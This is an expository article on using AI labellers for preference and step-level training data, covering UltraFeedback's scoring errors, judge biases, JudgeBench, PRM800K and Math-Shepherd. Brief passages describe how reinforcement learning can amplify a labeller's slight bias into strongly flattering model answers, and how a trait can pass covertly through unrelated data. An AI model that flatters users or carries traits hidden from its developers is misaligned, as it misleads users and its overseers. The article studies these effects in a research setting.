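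Lee and colleagues trained a reward model for summaries on both human and AI labels. Evaluators preferred summaries from a model trained with it to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 74% when the reward model used human labels alone. The difference was not significant. The researchers suggest trying AI feedback first, then collecting human preferences on the improved model's answers.

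Both studies pooled the data, but a developer can also use a few human labels to produce many more. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) describes training a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, on 500 of HH-RLHF's human labels. The probe then labelled other pairs. Training on its labels with DPO worked about as well as training on 1,000 to 2,500 original human labels. At Banerjee's price, the 500 labels would cost $650, compared with $1,300 to $3,250 for the larger sets. The probe learns whatever preferences the 500 labels contain, so it would also copy a tendency to favour polished mistakes. A later section covers sending people only the pairs that a model is likely to get wrong.

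### Why the synthetic data did so well

Banerjee's comparison is useful for someone choosing between ready-made datasets, but it doesn't show that AI labels are better than human ones. People and PaLM 2 labelled the same answers in Google's study, whereas Banerjee's human and synthetic sets also differ in their prompts and answers. The synthetic answers came from a model already trained to act as an assistant, and the models in the comparison first learned to imitate the preferred ones. Sharma's objection applies here too, because much of the benefit may have come from copying those answers. Training on the same synthetic pairs with random labels would show how much the labels contributed, but the paper reports no such test.

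The synthetic data was also more similar to the test data than HelpSteer3 was. Banerjee and colleagues modelled the synthetic conversations on HH-RLHF, which supplied the test prompts, and removed those with unusual lengths. HelpSteer3's samples are nearly six times as long on average. This mismatch may have offset the benefit of HelpSteer3's better labels or answers.

The price of the human data is very approximate. Banerjee and colleagues based it on *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), for which Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues spent at least $60,000 on crowd workers. That is about $1.30 to $1.55 per conversation, for 39,000 to 45,000 conversations. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations. But both figures are for whole conversations in which workers tried to provoke harmful replies, not for choosing between two answers.

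The price of $1.30 per pair is probably much too low for HelpSteer3, because at least three people labelled each pair in its general subset. At $1.30 per label, three labels would cost $3.90 per pair, and the $13,000 dataset would cost $39,000. Banerjee and colleagues checked only prices between $1.00 and $1.60. A higher price would strengthen the case for synthetic data on a small budget, but it wouldn't change the finding that 10,000 human pairs produced better results for two models than any amount of synthetic data tested.

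Price doesn't explain the result for summaries. Llama needed at most about 15,500 synthetic pairs for its best result with them, not vastly more than the 10,000 human pairs that gave a much lower win rate. The evaluation may explain some of the gap. The instructions for labelling the synthetic summaries and for judging the final ones both emphasised coverage, accuracy and coherence, and gave less weight to polished sentences. The synthetic labels therefore trained the models to meet the judge's criteria, while OpenAI's labellers had worked from different instructions.

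Two of the researchers checked the judge on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the judge 72% and 76% of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.21, so their summary labels are a weak standard for testing the judge. Models trained on the synthetic data wrote shorter answers than those trained on human data, so a preference for long answers can't explain the synthetic data's success. Google's results are more convincing on this point because people evaluated the final answers.

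The models were also small. A stronger model could write better synthetic answers and label them more accurately, which might raise the level at which synthetic data stops helping. The reference answers for helpfulness were easy to beat because they came from Anthropic's early models, so an 88% win rate against them doesn't show that a model can solve difficult problems.

Neither study tested technical answers. Google's evaluators could check a summary by reading a short Reddit post, which is much easier than finding an error in a proof or a program. Banerjee and colleagues left out HelpSteer3's science and code pairs. Lee and colleagues say that carefully trained human experts should remain the gold standard in areas such as medicine and law.

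In a better test for technical work, specialists and a strong model would label the same pairs. Researchers would then train a model on each set of labels and run the code each one writes, or check its final answers against known solutions. The test is worthwhile because AI labels would be much cheaper. A careful technical label would need more reasoning than Banerjee's labeller used, but even at 100 times the helpfulness price it would cost about $1, compared with the earlier estimate of $26.25 for three specialists.

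## One model labels a whole dataset: UltraFeedback

In 2023, developers outside the large companies had little preference data. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) gave them a large free dataset in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, had scored every answer. Many later datasets use a similar method, and some repeat its weaknesses.

### How GPT-4 scored the answers

The process had four steps:

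1. Cui and colleagues collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. About 21,000 were standard language tasks, 20,000 came from ShareGPT and 20,000 from two sets of AI-written requests. The rest were questions that tend to draw false answers.
2. For each prompt, they picked four of 17 models at random and collected an answer from each. The models ranged from GPT-4 to Pythia-12B, which is far weaker. Extra instructions, such as to be truthful, made the answers more varied.
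3. GPT-4 read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Honesty here means expressing doubt where it is due. GPT-4 also had a description of what each score meant, and explained its scores.
4. In a separate request for each answer, GPT-4 wrote a critique and gave an overall score out of 10.

A copy of the dataset on Hugging Face includes a request for things to do in Cairo with grandparents who can't walk far. One answer suggested whitewater rafting on the Nile and diving in the Red Sea. GPT-4's written feedback was that neither activity is available in Cairo and that the answer didn't account for the grandparents. GPT-4 gave the answer a 2 for instruction-following and a 3 for every other criterion.

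The scores yield about 340,000 preference pairs. At the GPT-4 prices used in the previous section, reading the answers and writing the critiques would cost roughly $17,000, assuming GPT-4 reads the answers once for each aspect and once for the critique. The scoring instructions and explanations would add to that. Having three specialists label each pair, at the earlier estimate of $26.25 per pair, would cost almost $9 million.

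To check GPT-4's labels, three students compared 400 pairs of answers, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with a student 59.7% of the time on average, and the students agreed with one another 55–58% of the time. With three options, chance agreement is about 33%, so kappa is roughly 0.40 for GPT-4 and 0.34 for the students. GPT-4 matched the students' majority verdict on 68.6% of pairs. It therefore predicted students' preferences about as well as another student would, which is a low standard for technical answers.

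GPT-4 and the students disagreed on the reasoning questions, which included code and mathematics. Cui and colleagues asked an expert to work out the correct answers, and the expert's results closely matched the students' verdicts. GPT-4 had recorded too few ties and too many losses for the model that Cui and colleagues had trained.

### A score of 10 for bad answers

Training usually needs one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt, so the scores had to be turned into pairs. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes the most common version, in which the highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the rejected one is picked at random from the other three. The AI company Hugging Face used this version to train Zephyr-7B-β, a popular small chatbot.

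The developers of another chatbot, Notus, sorted the data by score and found that some answers with an overall score of 10 had very negative critiques. dvilasuero, who wrote up the discovery, reports that the team first identified hundreds of such cases and then about 2,000.

Many of these answers should have had a score of 1. The mistake affected few answers, but an answer with a 10 becomes the chosen one unless another answer also has a 10. Training therefore rewarded some of the worst answers in the dataset over better ones.

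UltraFeedback later reviewed all 2,628 answers that had an overall score of 10. It changed the score to 1 if the four aspect scores averaged 2 or less, and kept the 10 if they averaged more than 4. GPT-4 scored the remaining answers again.

Before the correction, the Notus team ignored the overall scores and chose the answer with the highest average across the four aspects. This changed the chosen answer for about half of the prompts, although GPT-4 had judged the same answers both times and only the form of the question differed. Picking one of the four answers at random would have changed 75%. The faulty 10s can explain only a small part of the change, since 2,628 answers can affect at most 4% of prompts. The rest must come from ties and from real differences between GPT-4's two sets of scores.

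Notus, trained on the new pairs, beat Zephyr on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to compare chatbots' answers. This suggests that the aspect scores were better, though Zephyr was trained on pairs that still contained the faulty 10s.

Averaging the scores can rank a less accurate answer above a more accurate one. Suppose one answer to a medical question gets 5 for helpfulness, 5 for instruction-following, 3 for honesty and 2 for truthfulness. Its average of 3.75 beats the 3.5 of a more accurate answer that gets 3, 3, 4 and 4. *Helpful or Safe?* makes a similar point about safety, arguing that reducing several scores to a single verdict forces a choice between values whenever they conflict. For technical answers, a developer could require a minimum truthfulness score before comparing anything else.

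### What UltraFeedback trained, and what replaced it

Cui and colleagues used the data to train a reward model, which they then used to train a chatbot with 13 billion parameters. The training mostly made the chatbot's answers more appealing. Its average win rate on three tests, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 52.9% to 69.7%. On nine standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, its average score rose by only one point, and it still trailed GPT-3.5 on mathematics and code.

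Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, trained the same models with DPO on five public datasets. These are some of their results for a version of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training data | Mathematics (MATH) | Programming (HumanEval) | Average of 14 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 12.1 | 57.9 | 50.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.8 | 61.6 | 51.4 |
| HelpSteer, labelled by people | 14.9 | 59.2 | 50.4 |
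| Code-Preference-Pairs | 15.1 | 70.7 | 50.2 |
| TuluDPO | 22.7 | 67.2 | 54.0 |

TuluDPO, the preference data behind the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 models, did best overall. Code-Preference-Pairs, which contains only programming tasks, did best on those but lowered several other scores. UltraFeedback contains the questions from TruthfulQA, one of the 14 tests, so that part of its average may be too high.

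Djuhera and colleagues also scored the pairs with a separate reward model. In four of the datasets, including UltraFeedback and TuluDPO, it scored the chosen answer higher than the rejected one in only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the disagreements may be the reward model's mistakes rather than wrong labels. Removing pairs with weak support, along with poor prompts and duplicates, produced a mixture that was 30% smaller than TuluDPO and gave better results.

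Newer methods use fewer labels or none. One, called delta learning, has a large and a small model from the same family answer each prompt, and always treats the large model's answer as the better one. The Allen Institute for AI used this for Olmo 3. It costs almost nothing, but nobody checks the answers, so a technical prompt can end up with the large model's wrong answer marked as better than the small model's right one.

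Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, kept the AI labeller but chose more carefully what to show it. For each prompt, 30 models write answers, and a reward model predicts a score for each, with a margin of uncertainty. One version of the method then selects the two answers with the largest plausible gap:

plausible gap = (score of A + its margin) − (score of B − its margin)

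Suppose answer A has a predicted score of 2 ± 0.5, B has −1 ± 1 and C has −0.5 ± 2. The gap could be as large as 4.5 between A and B, and 5 between A and C. The method therefore sends A and C to the labeller, even though B has a lower predicted score than C. The new labels then improve the reward model for the next batch.

This matched or beat earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. Pairs with a wide gap are also easier to label correctly. But if the reward model can't identify correct proofs, a wide predicted gap may only mean that one proof looks better than the other.

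### How often an AI labeller recognises the correct answer

Most preference data has no correct label to compare with, so none of these results shows how often an AI labeller is right about a technical pair. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* to measure this. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions with known answers several times each, kept only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so they are similar in style, and a judge can't succeed by choosing the more polished one.

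The 350 pairs cover four areas, and each judge sees every pair in both orders:

| Judge | Knowledge (154 pairs) | Reasoning (98) | Mathematics (56) | Coding (42) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| o1-preview | 66.2% | 79.6% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 75.4% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 80.9% |

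If each area counts equally, the overall scores are 59.8%, 64.8%, 79.3% and 86.2%.

JudgeBench gives a judge no credit for a pair if it picks a different answer when the order changes, so guessing at random each time would score 25%. Random guessing would score 50% only if the judge guessed once per pair and kept that guess in both orders. Most of the models specially trained as judges scored below 50%, and one scored 13%.

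The two strongest judges in the table are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning at length helped greatly with logic and code but much less with knowledge. It lets a model find a bug by tracing the program, but it can't supply a fact about a drug that the model never learned. Raising o3-mini's effort from low to high improved its coding score from 83% to 100% and its knowledge score from 63% to 68%.

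Tan and colleagues also had models solve the coding problems themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of them but picked the correct program in only 64% of pairs. GPT-4o solved 74% and picked correctly in 60%. In mathematics, by contrast, GPT-4o solved 59% of the problems and judged 75% of the pairs correctly. RLHF relies on judging being easier than doing, which was not true of these models on code. A labeller that writes its own solution first and compares it with both answers might do better, and running the programs would be better still.

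Those scores are now out of date. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a small sample of JudgeBench pairs. Kimi-K3 scored 93.5% and Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model, scored 90.9%. The sample is too small to rank these two, but the best current labellers clearly get most of these pairs right. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 71.4%, so a recent, capable model isn't necessarily a good labeller.

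Reward models still make many mistakes on harder comparisons. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a Skywork reward model scored 94.0% on RewardBench, where most comparisons are easier, and 71.1% on JudgeBench. A developer who buys accurate labels may lose some of that accuracy when training a smaller reward model on them.

### Models as expert annotators

JudgeBench's questions come from exams, puzzles and programming contests, whereas professional work also involves applying detailed guidelines to messy documents. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six models 1,000 items that experts in finance, law and biomedicine had already labelled, along with the experts' guidelines.

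The best model without extended reasoning, Gemini 2.0 Flash, matched the experts on 68.7% of items. Its scores ranged from 86.5% on contract clauses to 47% on another legal task. Asking models to think step by step lowered their average scores. Of the two reasoning models, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet was significantly better than the others, and only on two of the five datasets. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the models misread the specialised guidelines, in which case more reasoning would only build on the misreading.

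Later models seem to do better. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compared AI judges with legal experts who had assessed the same work. Agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.726 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.715 for GPT-5.4. The researchers chose GPT-5.4 despite its slightly lower kappa because its errors were more balanced. The Gemini and Claude judges wrongly failed more than three items for every one they wrongly passed, whereas GPT-5.4 wrongly failed about 1.3.

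He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, asked whether a model could replace one member of a group of labellers without changing how much the group agreed. They replaced each person in turn and remeasured agreement, repeating this on hundreds of random samples of the items. They then tested whether the change in agreement was small enough to ignore. It was for film ratings (p = 0.004), but they couldn't show that it was for judgements of whether political claims were true (p = 0.155).

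The second result shows only that the data couldn't rule out a difference between the model and the fact-checkers. The first result doesn't prove that the model rated films well, because people differ so much about films that an unusual rater hardly stands out. A labeller who is wrong about a factual claim stands out more, because they disagree with everyone who is right.

### Answer order

The remaining mistakes matter most if they are systematic, because a single model labels every pair with the same biases. One is position bias, which Google's labeller also showed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested for it by having models compare two similar answers by GPT-3.5, then swapping the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and an early version of Claude did so in only 24%. In most of the other cases, each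 model favoured whichever answer came first.

Position bias is weaker in newer models but hasn't gone away. Cao and colleagues excluded two of their 21 judges from part of their analysis because of severe position bias.

Averaging the results from both orders, as Google did, doubles the number of queries and can't correct the label when the labeller's choice depends on the order. A developer can instead discard pairs on which the two results conflict, or query each pair once in a random order, which halves the number of queries and turns position bias into random error. All three methods are more complicated when the labeller sees four answers together, as in UltraFeedback, because four answers can appear in 24 orders.

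### Length and formatting

Zheng and colleagues also took answers containing numbered lists, had GPT-4 reword the lists, and added the reworded items to the originals. The longer versions contained no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude each preferred them 91% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred them 9% of the time.

That trick was obvious, but more ordinary padding still worked on GPT-4. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's normal answers with those it gave when told to be brief or detailed. The detailed answers had a win rate of 64.3%, and the brief ones 22.9%. Some of that gap is fair because detail can be useful, but it is far too large to come from a change of instructions alone.

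Their remedy resembles Google's length adjustment, but it also accounts for the models involved and the difficulty of the prompt. It changed the two win rates to 51.6% and 41.9%. The corrected chatbot rankings matched human votes more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.94 to 0.98.

This corrects the average over many comparisons, which is enough for a test. Each label in a training set has to be right, so it is safer there to pair answers of similar length or to make sure that the longer answer wins about half the time.

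Whether longer answers tend to be better depends on the data. Cao and colleagues found that the preferred answers tended to be wordier in Nectar, a set of AI-ranked chatbot answers, but less wordy in a set drawn from questions with checkable answers. A labeller that has learned from general conversation to favour long answers may therefore be wrong more often on the technical pairs where correctness counts.

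Formatting can have a similar effect. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues created a clear bias in a reward model by adding pairs that favoured features such as bold text and lists, even though these made up less than 1% of its training data. UltraFeedback's makers tried to prevent this by including strong and weak models from the same family, so that the same style would appear in both good and bad answers. They warn that AI labellers can favour certain positions, lengths and styles, but they didn't measure how much GPT-4 did so.

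### A labeller's own writing

GPT-4 also scored its own answers. Four of the 17 models were picked at random to answer each prompt, so GPT-4 would have been one of them on about 24% of prompts. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's win rate was about 10 percentage points higher when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were, and Claude's was about 25 points higher when Claude was the judge. But both models also favoured some of their competitors more than people did, so the researchers couldn't tell whether this was self-preference.

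Two tests from 2026 found no sign of it in newer models. In *Legal Research Bench*, each judge agreed least with the experts on answers from its own maker's models, but it didn't grade them more leniently. In *MCP-Atlas*, three judges graded 1,000 tasks in which models used software tools. Claude Opus 4.7 came second when Gemini was the judge, third with GPT-5.4 and fifth with Claude Opus 4.6. Both tests gave judges specific things to check, which leaves less room for preference than asking which of two answers is better.

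A model also tends to miss its own mistakes, which is a reason not to let it label its own technical answers. When Tan and colleagues rebuilt JudgeBench with pairs of answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. Self-preference can't explain the drop, because Claude had written both answers in each pair. GPT-4o's score fell too, but by less than three points.

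Preference leakage, which is harder to notice, occurs when a judge favours a model because that model learned from data produced by the judge or a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named the problem in *Preference Leakage*. They trained copies of the same small model on answers from different large models, then had the large models judge the results. Most of the large models favoured the copy trained on their own answers. The effect was weaker when the small model learned from preference pairs through DPO than when it learned by imitating answers.

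GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback's training data and then judged the trained chatbots, so the early results could be biased in their favour. Cui and colleagues checked 266 comparisons with other judges. Their chatbot's average win rate was 67.3% with GPT-4 as the judge, 64.3% with people and 76.1% with Claude 3 Sonnet. Since an unrelated model gave the highest figure, GPT-4's double role probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. On individual tests, the win rates from people and GPT-4 differed by 11 points in one direction and 15 in the other.

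### Can labels alone pass on a trait?

A label says only which answer is better, so it may seem too simple to carry a labeller's personality. Taken together, though, a labeller's choices reveal its priorities. Cao and colleagues had 21 models compare more than 50,000 pairs on 87 qualities, such as clarity and correctness, and also choose an overall winner. They then estimated how much weight each model gave to each quality:

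P(model chooses A) = sigmoid(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d records which answer has more of a quality, each w is that quality's weight, and b is any leaning towards A regardless of these qualities. The formula predicted about 82% of a model's choices. Weights from one half of the data closely matched those from the other half, but the weights differed considerably between models. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

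A reward model trained on such labels would tend to learn the same weights. Reinforcement learning can then exaggerate them, turning a slight preference in the labels into a strong one in the model. Suppose a labeller chooses the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. A reward model fitted to those choices would score the flattering answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If training fully optimises the score minus a penalty for diverging from the starting model, it multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e^(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, a model that had flattered half the time would do so 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, a common choice, it would do so 98% of the time. Real training usually stops well before that point.

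Some traits can also spread through data with no visible connection to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. After training on those lists, a copy of the original model named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different starting models.

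In the owl experiment, the student imitated text its teacher had written. With preference labels, the student can write both answers and the labeller only picks one, so the student receives much less information from the labeller. The experiment therefore doesn't show that labels can carry a hidden trait in the same way. But a labeller can still pass on a trait without a hidden channel if its ordinary choices consistently favour that trait.

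As a remedy, Cao and colleagues kept each model's judgements of the separate qualities but learned new weights for them from labels that reflected the desired standard. Average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. In tests with less data on four models, learning the weights from 256 labels per source worked better than retraining the model on the same labels. A developer could buy those few hundred labels from specialists.

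New weights help only if the underlying judgements are sound. When two models chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the separate qualities, but on only 66.0% of judgements about whether the final answer was correct. Where they disagreed about correctness, at least one model was wrong about the quality that matters most in technical work.

### Repeated votes and panels

A model can easily judge the same pair many times, and Banerjee's labeller compared each pair 32 times. Repetition averages out the randomness in the model's choices and shows which answer it favours and how consistently. But if the model usually gets a pair wrong, more votes make the wrong label more likely to win, as happens with a crowd. A unanimous vote therefore doesn't show that the label is right, because the model may be making the same mistake every time.

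Tseng and colleagues found that taking the majority label from five attempts raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's agreement with the experts by 0.2 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 0.7. Asking a model to criticise and revise its own labels lowered agreement for both models.

A panel of different models can do better if the models make different mistakes. Voting can't correct errors that all the models share, and models from the same family, or trained on the same AI-labelled data, are likely to share more errors.

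In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found that a panel of three smaller models from different makers generally matched human judgements better than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the cost. Tseng and colleagues let three models read one another's reasoning and revise their labels, for up to two rounds. This beat a simple majority vote, but the panels still mislabelled some items that one model had initially labelled correctly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its labels, even when they were wrong, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash sometimes changed correct ones.

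Developers can use the disagreements to choose which pairs to send to a person. Mistakes that every model makes will go unnoticed unless specialists also check a random sample of the unanimous labels.

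## Labelling the steps of mathematical solutions: PRM800K and its automatic replacements

Many mathematical problems have a known final answer, so a program can check a model's result against the answer key and catch errors that every labeller misses. But a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and a wrong answer doesn't show where the reasoning failed. Step labels address both problems by recording whether each step of a worked solution is correct. OpenAI paid people to produce about 800,000 of these labels, and other developers have since tried to produce them automatically.

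### How OpenAI collected PRM800K

OpenAI described PRM800K in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). Its problems came from MATH, a collection of high-school competition questions, and a version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions with one step per line. In the talk *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman (2023) said that OpenAI ended up recruiting doctoral students in mathematics and physics as labellers, who wanted a job like a teaching assistant's at slightly better pay.

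In one problem in the labelling interface, the task is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. A solution might start with x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, where x is the numerator, then multiply out to get 5x = 6x − 14 and conclude that x = 14. Each of these steps is correct and makes progress, so labellers mark it "positive". A correct step that makes no progress, such as repeating an earlier equation, is "neutral". The step 5x = 6x − 7 would be "negative", because the 7 should have been doubled. For nearly all of the data, labelling stopped at the first negative step. Labellers could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one method.

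OpenAI generated many solutions for each problem, scored them with its current reward model, and sent labellers the highest-scoring ones whose final answer was wrong. The reward model had clearly scored at least one step wrongly in each of these, so labelling them was likely to improve it. OpenAI did this over ten rounds, retraining the reward model between rounds. In a smaller simulation, with a large reward model in place of the labellers, a similar selection method matched the results of random selection with about 2.6 times less data.

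This selection also made the labellers' job easier. The crowd workers who missed most errors in assertive answers didn't know whether there was anything to find, whereas OpenAI's labellers could usually see that the final answer was wrong. That might have tempted them to mark a correct step as wrong, but about 13% of the solutions in this phase reached the correct answer, including some that OpenAI had deliberately added.

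Labellers first took a test of 30 solutions in which researchers had marked the steps that could reasonably count as wrong. Those who matched the researchers at least 75% of the time could start work. OpenAI then mixed 10 to 20 more such problems into each round, removed labellers whose accuracy fell too far, and used common mistakes to improve the labellers' training material. The company collected 1,085,590 labels. About a quarter of them were not used for training, because they came from quality checks or from steps that the labeller couldn't judge.

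### Step labels against final answers

Lightman and colleagues trained a process reward model on the step labels and an outcome reward model only on whether the final answer was right. The process reward model gives each step a probability of being correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. A single doubtful step can therefore give an otherwise convincing solution a low score. Ten steps at 99% each give a score of 0.90, but if one of them drops to 30%, the score falls to 0.27.

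For each of 500 test problems, the language model generated up to 1,860 solutions, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. The reward model trained on step labels selected a solution with the right final answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the one trained on final-answer labels. Taking the most common answer gave 69.6%. Step labels also helped on recent exam questions in physics, chemistry and calculus, although all the training problems came from MATH.

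This comparison didn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the final-answer model had been trained on different solutions and about ten times as many. The researchers therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, again with the large reward model as the labeller. Step labels still produced much better results. Part of the reason is that final-answer labels count solutions as correct even when they are right by luck. When the large reward model supplied the whole-solution labels and rejected those cases, results improved but remained below those from step labels. The remaining advantage is probably that step labels show where the mistake is, whereas a reward model trained only on the fact that a 20-line solution failed must infer which line was wrong.

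OpenAI used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, so the experiment doesn't show how much step labels would have helped in reinforcement learning.

### What expert checking costs

Lightman called a million step labels very expensive and said that OpenAI had only one attempt at the full-scale experiment. *MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) is a later benchmark of 6,000 items that tests whether models can find errors. To build it, 30 science and engineering graduates and 10 reviewers spent two months checking AI-written mathematics problems and solutions, at a cost of about $50,000. Two people solved and labelled each item independently, and an expert reviewed their labels.

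That is $8.33 per item, or $12.50 if the $50,000 covers only the 4,000 questions and not the 2,000 answers. The paper is unclear on this. Either figure is low for three people's work, given the earlier estimate of $8.75 for a single specialist's label. The 40 people would have averaged $1,250 each, so they presumably worked part-time or for modest pay. At MathDebugger's prices, checking the roughly 100,000 solutions in PRM800K would cost about $0.8 million to $1.3 million. OpenAI's actual cost could be quite different, since American doctoral students probably earn more per hour but its process may have needed fewer people per solution.

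Agreement was high by the standards of preference data. Kappa for judging whether an item was correct was 0.87–0.88 on items based on primary-school problems and 0.72–0.76 on items based on MATH. It is much clearer whether a derivation is valid than which of two chatbot answers is more helpful.

Labelling costs rise steeply with difficulty. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had 52 people grade each step of AI solutions to open-ended problems at the limit of what models could do. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average and reviewing it took 63, even though graders could use software and language models. At $35 an hour, that is $52.50 for grading and about $37 for a review. With three rounds of review, a solution would cost about $160 if each round took that long. A mathematician who can check such work would also expect more than $35 an hour.

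### Scoring a step by finishing the solution

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to produce step labels with no human labeller. It treats a step as good if a model can get from there to the right answer:

1. Take a solution to a problem with a known answer and cut it off after the step in question.
2. Have a language model, the "completer", finish the solution N times.
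3. Compare each final answer with the known one.
4. Turn the results into a label. A soft label is the share of completions that are right. A hard label is "correct" if at least one of them is right and "incorrect" otherwise.

In the fraction problem, with eight completions per step, seven completions from the correct line 5x = 6x − 14 might reach 14 and one make a mistake. The soft label would then be 7/8 = 0.875, and the hard label would be "correct".

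If the solution is cut off after the wrong line, 5x = 6x − 7, six of the eight completions continue from it and answer 7. One corrects the line and gets 14. Another finds x = 7 but reports the denominator by mistake, which is 3 × 7 − 7 = 14. Two of the eight therefore have the right answer, so the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is "correct", although the step is wrong. The method can't distinguish a corrected error or a lucky mistake from sound reasoning.

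The opposite failure appears on harder problems. Suppose a solution opens with a valid but unusual substitution, and the completer fails in all eight attempts to finish the solution from there. The substitution gets a soft label of 0 and a hard label of "incorrect", even though the failures came from the completer's limited ability.

More completions can't fix both problems. If each completion has a probability s of reaching the right answer, the chance of a hard label of "correct" is

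1 − (1 − s)^N

With s = 10%, the chance that at least one completion reaches the correct answer is 34% for four completions, 57% for eight and 81% for sixteen. More completions therefore make the label more accurate when the step is right but difficult to continue, and less accurate when it is wrong but easy to repair. Soft labels don't distinguish the two cases either, since they settle near 0.1 in both.

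Wang, Li and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand to check the method. Hard labels were right 86% of the time with four completions, and less often with more. These steps came from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and the completer had 70 billion parameters. A completer with only 7 billion parameters labelled the training data, much of which came from the harder MATH problems, so those labels may well have been worse.

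Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on these step labels still raised Mistral 7B's score on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% for a reward model trained on final answers. In the researchers' tests, a reward model trained on their labels was also better at picking good solutions to MATH problems than one trained on PRM800K. However, their dataset was four times as large, and PRM800K contains solutions written by GPT-4, which differ from those of the weaker models they tested.

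The method uses computation instead of paid labellers. A ten-step solution needs up to 80 completions, but Wang, Li and colleagues say this still costs far less than human labels.

### The Qwen team's comparison

Alibaba's Qwen team began with the same method and was disappointed by the results. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on step labels from each of three sources, which were completions, an AI labeller and people. The AI labeller, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged each step of the same 860,000 solutions that the team had labelled with completions. The human labels came from PRM800K.

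The researchers tested each reward model in two ways. ProcessBench asks it to find the first wrong step in a solution or to report that there is none. Its score, known as F1, combines the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds the first error (a) with the share of sound solutions that it accepts (b):

F1 = 2ab/(a + b)

A model that accepts everything finds no errors and scores 0. In the second test, the reward model picks one of eight solutions, and only the final answer counts.

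| Source of step labels | Samples | Finding the first error (F1) | Picking one of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Completions, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| AI labeller, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels produced the best model for finding errors, with less than a third as many samples as the Qwen data. The gap was widest on competition problems. On the hardest set, the model trained on Qwen's completions found the first error in 12% of flawed solutions, compared with 30% for the model trained on human labels. It also wrongly faulted 46% of sound solutions, compared with 14%. That high rate would be expected if many of the Qwen labels had marked valid steps as wrong because the completer got stuck.

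Some of PRM800K's lead may come from OpenAI's choice of convincing wrong solutions, since the human labels cover different solutions from the other labels. The comparison between labels from completions and labels from the AI labeller is fairer because both cover the same data.

In the second test the order nearly reverses, but the differences are small, and taking the most common of the eight answers beat all four reward models, with 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the test checking only final answers, so that a reward model scores higher if it misses the flaw in a solution with a lucky answer than if it rejects that solution. A developer who relied on this test alone would have chosen labels that were worse for training a model to find errors. On 259 hard solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, a model trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the error 1.2% of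 the time, and one trained on PRM800K found it 28.2% of the time.

### Keeping only the labels on which two methods agree

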